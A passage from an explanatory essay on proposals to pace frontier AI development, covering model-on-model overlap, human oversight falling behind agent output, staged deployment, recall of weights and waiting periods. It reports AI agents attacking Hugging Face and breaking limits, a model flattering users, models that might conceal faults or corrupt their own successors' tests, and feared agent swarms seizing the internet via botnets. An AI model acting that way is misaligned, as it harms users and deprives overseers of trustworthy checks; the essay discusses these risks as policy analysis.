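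Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In his November essay, he says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic also leads a race to build stronger AI, which makes its rivals hurry. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Neither offers data on which effect is larger.

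Overlap may be the most serious problem in training. Companies now use each new model to write code and run experiments for the next one. If they do this before testing the new model properly, a hidden fault could affect its successor's code, data or tests. COVID-19 vaccine makers overlapped their work safely because they could throw away the doses if a trial failed. An AI company can throw away a bad model too, but only if it notices the fault, and the faulty model may have helped write the tests. Overlap does less harm in deployment, where a company can test several versions at once, as Mozilla does.

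### Research that people can't keep up with

AI agents may also increase the number of mistakes by giving people too much to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

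OpenAI's figure measures running time, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of research output for every human day. An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures.

Even so, checking could take a lot of time. If checking one agent-workday takes a tenth of a person's day, checking 3.1 of them takes about two and a half hours. If it takes a third of a day, checking them all takes slightly more than the whole day, and people have to skip some checks or leave them to other agents. Agents also still need supervision while they work. Someone at OpenAI had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

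OpenAI hasn't said how much of the agents' work its staff check, so we can't tell whether the staff have fallen behind. The same risk exists in deployment if agents write a product's code, although tests and staged rollouts can catch some of the mistakes. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on how much people trust their monitoring. If he is right, a company whose checks can't keep up will have to slow down unless it is willing to be careless.

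### Learning from gradual deployment

The best technical argument for releasing models early is that users find faults that testers don't. Sam Altman made this argument in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* and added that gradual deployment gives society time to adapt.

Suppose a company first releases a new model to 1 percent of its users, who account for 10 million of a billion uses. If the model fails three times in 10,000 uses, ten failures will occur within about the first 33,000 uses, and a company monitoring for them can stop the release then. If all 10 million uses pass without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 300 in a billion uses. That is a thousandth of the bound from 10,000 tests, and it is based on real use.

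Fixing failures after release works only if the company notices them and can tolerate a few. Facebook and Mozilla could notice and tolerate most software faults, and OpenAI saw within two days that its GPT-4o update was flattering people. But a company might not notice for months that people had become emotionally dependent on a model, and it could not tolerate even one case of a model helping somebody make a dangerous pathogen.

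In training, feedback often comes from incidents inside the company. Pachocki points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke other limits but never tried to trick people into giving them access. He uses this to show that one common way of training good behaviour depends on which situations the training covers. After the attack, OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and strengthened its defences. OpenAI learned from an attack that did little damage, but Amodei worries in his September essay that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

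Smaller changes help less with AI than with ordinary software. Training a new model adjusts all of its weights together, so nobody can switch off one new ability the way Mozilla switches off a feature. Faster improvement also makes each release a bigger step, and releasing more often makes the steps smaller only if it spreads the same progress over more releases. Companies can still make small, separate changes to how they deploy a model, such as adding a filter or removing a tool.

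### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls before the company restored access. A company could also withdraw a model after discovering a fault.

A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. It can publish a better version, but people can keep the old one and remove its safeguards. Outsiders can study the weights for as long as they like, which is better access than most testers get, but people may already be using the model by the time they find a danger. A long test before release is therefore much more valuable for a downloadable model than for an equally capable hosted one. The developer of a hosted model also loses the ability to recall it if someone steals the weights,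 which is one reason to spend extra time on security. Amodei says that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

AI products also change after testing. A tablet sold five years after a trial contains the same drug as the trial tablets, but an AI company can alter a model every week, and its customers can connect it to tools that no tester tried. Even a thorough test soon becomes out of date, so regular testing after release would help more than doubling the length of the first test, at least for hosted models that change often.

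None of this helps if the damage happens before release, as it did at Hugging Face. The recent proposals for slowing AI therefore focus on training and internal use.

### The case for pacing

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want the option to buy time to deal with risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They say that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they asked for the means to slow down later, not to slow down now. IFP, a US think tank that assessed their claims, found evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research but said that the resulting acceleration and risks were less well understood. It supported some preparation.

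The evidence on races supports part of the letter. Scientists did better work on important proteins when they had less reason to race, and a shared limit could affect AI companies similarly. But those scientists were trying to produce structures that others could use. A limit on AI companies would reduce the pressure to race without guaranteeing that anyone used the extra time for safety.

Amodei proposed in November that a company should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

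A waiting period deals directly with overlap. NASA held its main readiness review for Challenger four days before inspectors finished examining the previous shuttle's boosters, so even a short wait would have given the reviewers important evidence. But a wait helps only if the evidence arrives before it ends. A wait of 60 to 90 days is roughly two to three times as long as the 20 business days that the European code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, while Anthropic's 14 days is half as long. Nobody knows how long testers need to find a fault that a model conceals.

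Many critics judge the wait by how much it would delay more powerful AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. These estimates are very uncertain, and the two-month estimate generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by taking many steps that were each too small to count.

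Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. In August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, its newest model, after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI's records show that over the following week, the computing power used for certain kinds of training on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Researchers moved much of it to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. This was one week at one company, but it suggests that pausing one model slows a company very little.

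Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation almost absurdly short. Even if six more generations separated today's models from dangerous ones, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China.

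The disagreement is about what a delay needs to achieve. If the main danger is an undetected fault in the newest model, a wait can be worthwhile even if it barely slows progress, because people can examine the model before it helps build another. If nobody yet knows how to align much stronger models, a few weeks won't be enough. The drug and spacecraft records are mostly about faults in products that people broadly knew how to build, so they support using time to find faults more than using it to learn how to align stronger models.

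Pachocki, who argues for slowing down, works at a company that is trying to automate AI research. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

### The case for speed

Pachocki also says the best reason to keep building smarter models quickly is that people need them for defence. Such models could find weaknesses in important computer systems before attackers do, stop rogue agents, and help invent new protections. Kahn calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI, but it isn't necessarily so. Browser makers protect users by releasing fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws, and a stronger model could help defenders in the same way if they got it first.

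But defensive work still needs checks. CrowdStrike was defending its customers when it sent out its faulty file, and Pachocki himself warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness.

Slower AI progress could also slow safety research. Pachocki notes that some of the main advances in alignment came from general progress in AI. For example, developers could read a model's reasoning only after they had built models that reasoned in words. This challenges forecasts such as Gan's, in which safety research continues at its own pace during a slowdown. The argument is weaker against a short wait, because testers would still have the new model to study.

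Delay could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. In September, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If its medical benefits would save 1.2 million lives a year, a waiting period that postponed them by two months would lead to 200,000 deaths. The delay would still save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than 1 in 40,000. But we have no way to measure a change that small, so this calculation mostly shows why people who believe in such a catastrophe give little weight to the deaths from delay. People who don't believe in it have as much reason to count those deaths as they would if a drug were delayed.

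### Regulatory capture

Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation has led critics to accuse it of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to benefit itself. The suspicion is understandable when the leading companies ask for rules themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is critical of unregulated AI companies but raises a similar concern, since Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a limit on progress could protect its lead.

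The motive doesn't settle whether the plan would work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who is well ahead can be careful and still win, so a rule that protected Anthropic's lead might both enrich the company and reduce the danger. Industry influence doesn't always slow approval, since the fees that drug companies pay under PDUFA sped up reviews. The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to keep companies from writing the rules or choosing their own evaluators.

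*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks companies that want to slow down should do so without asking for anything in return. He would rely on product liability, which lets injured people sue, instead of requiring approval. He says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and says that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. His position on lawsuits weakens the charge of regulatory capture a little, because a company using regulation to protect itself would probably want that immunity.

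Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but Boeing could expect lawsuits if the 737 MAX crashed and still relied on a single sensor. Liability also works poorly for the worst cases, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each delayed some of their work by weeks on their own, but a unilateral delay of years would be much harder. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to agree. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there is "zero chance" of such a slowdown, because Elon Musk would never slow down. Three months later, Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first plan, though agreeing with an essay is much easier for a company than stopping a training run.
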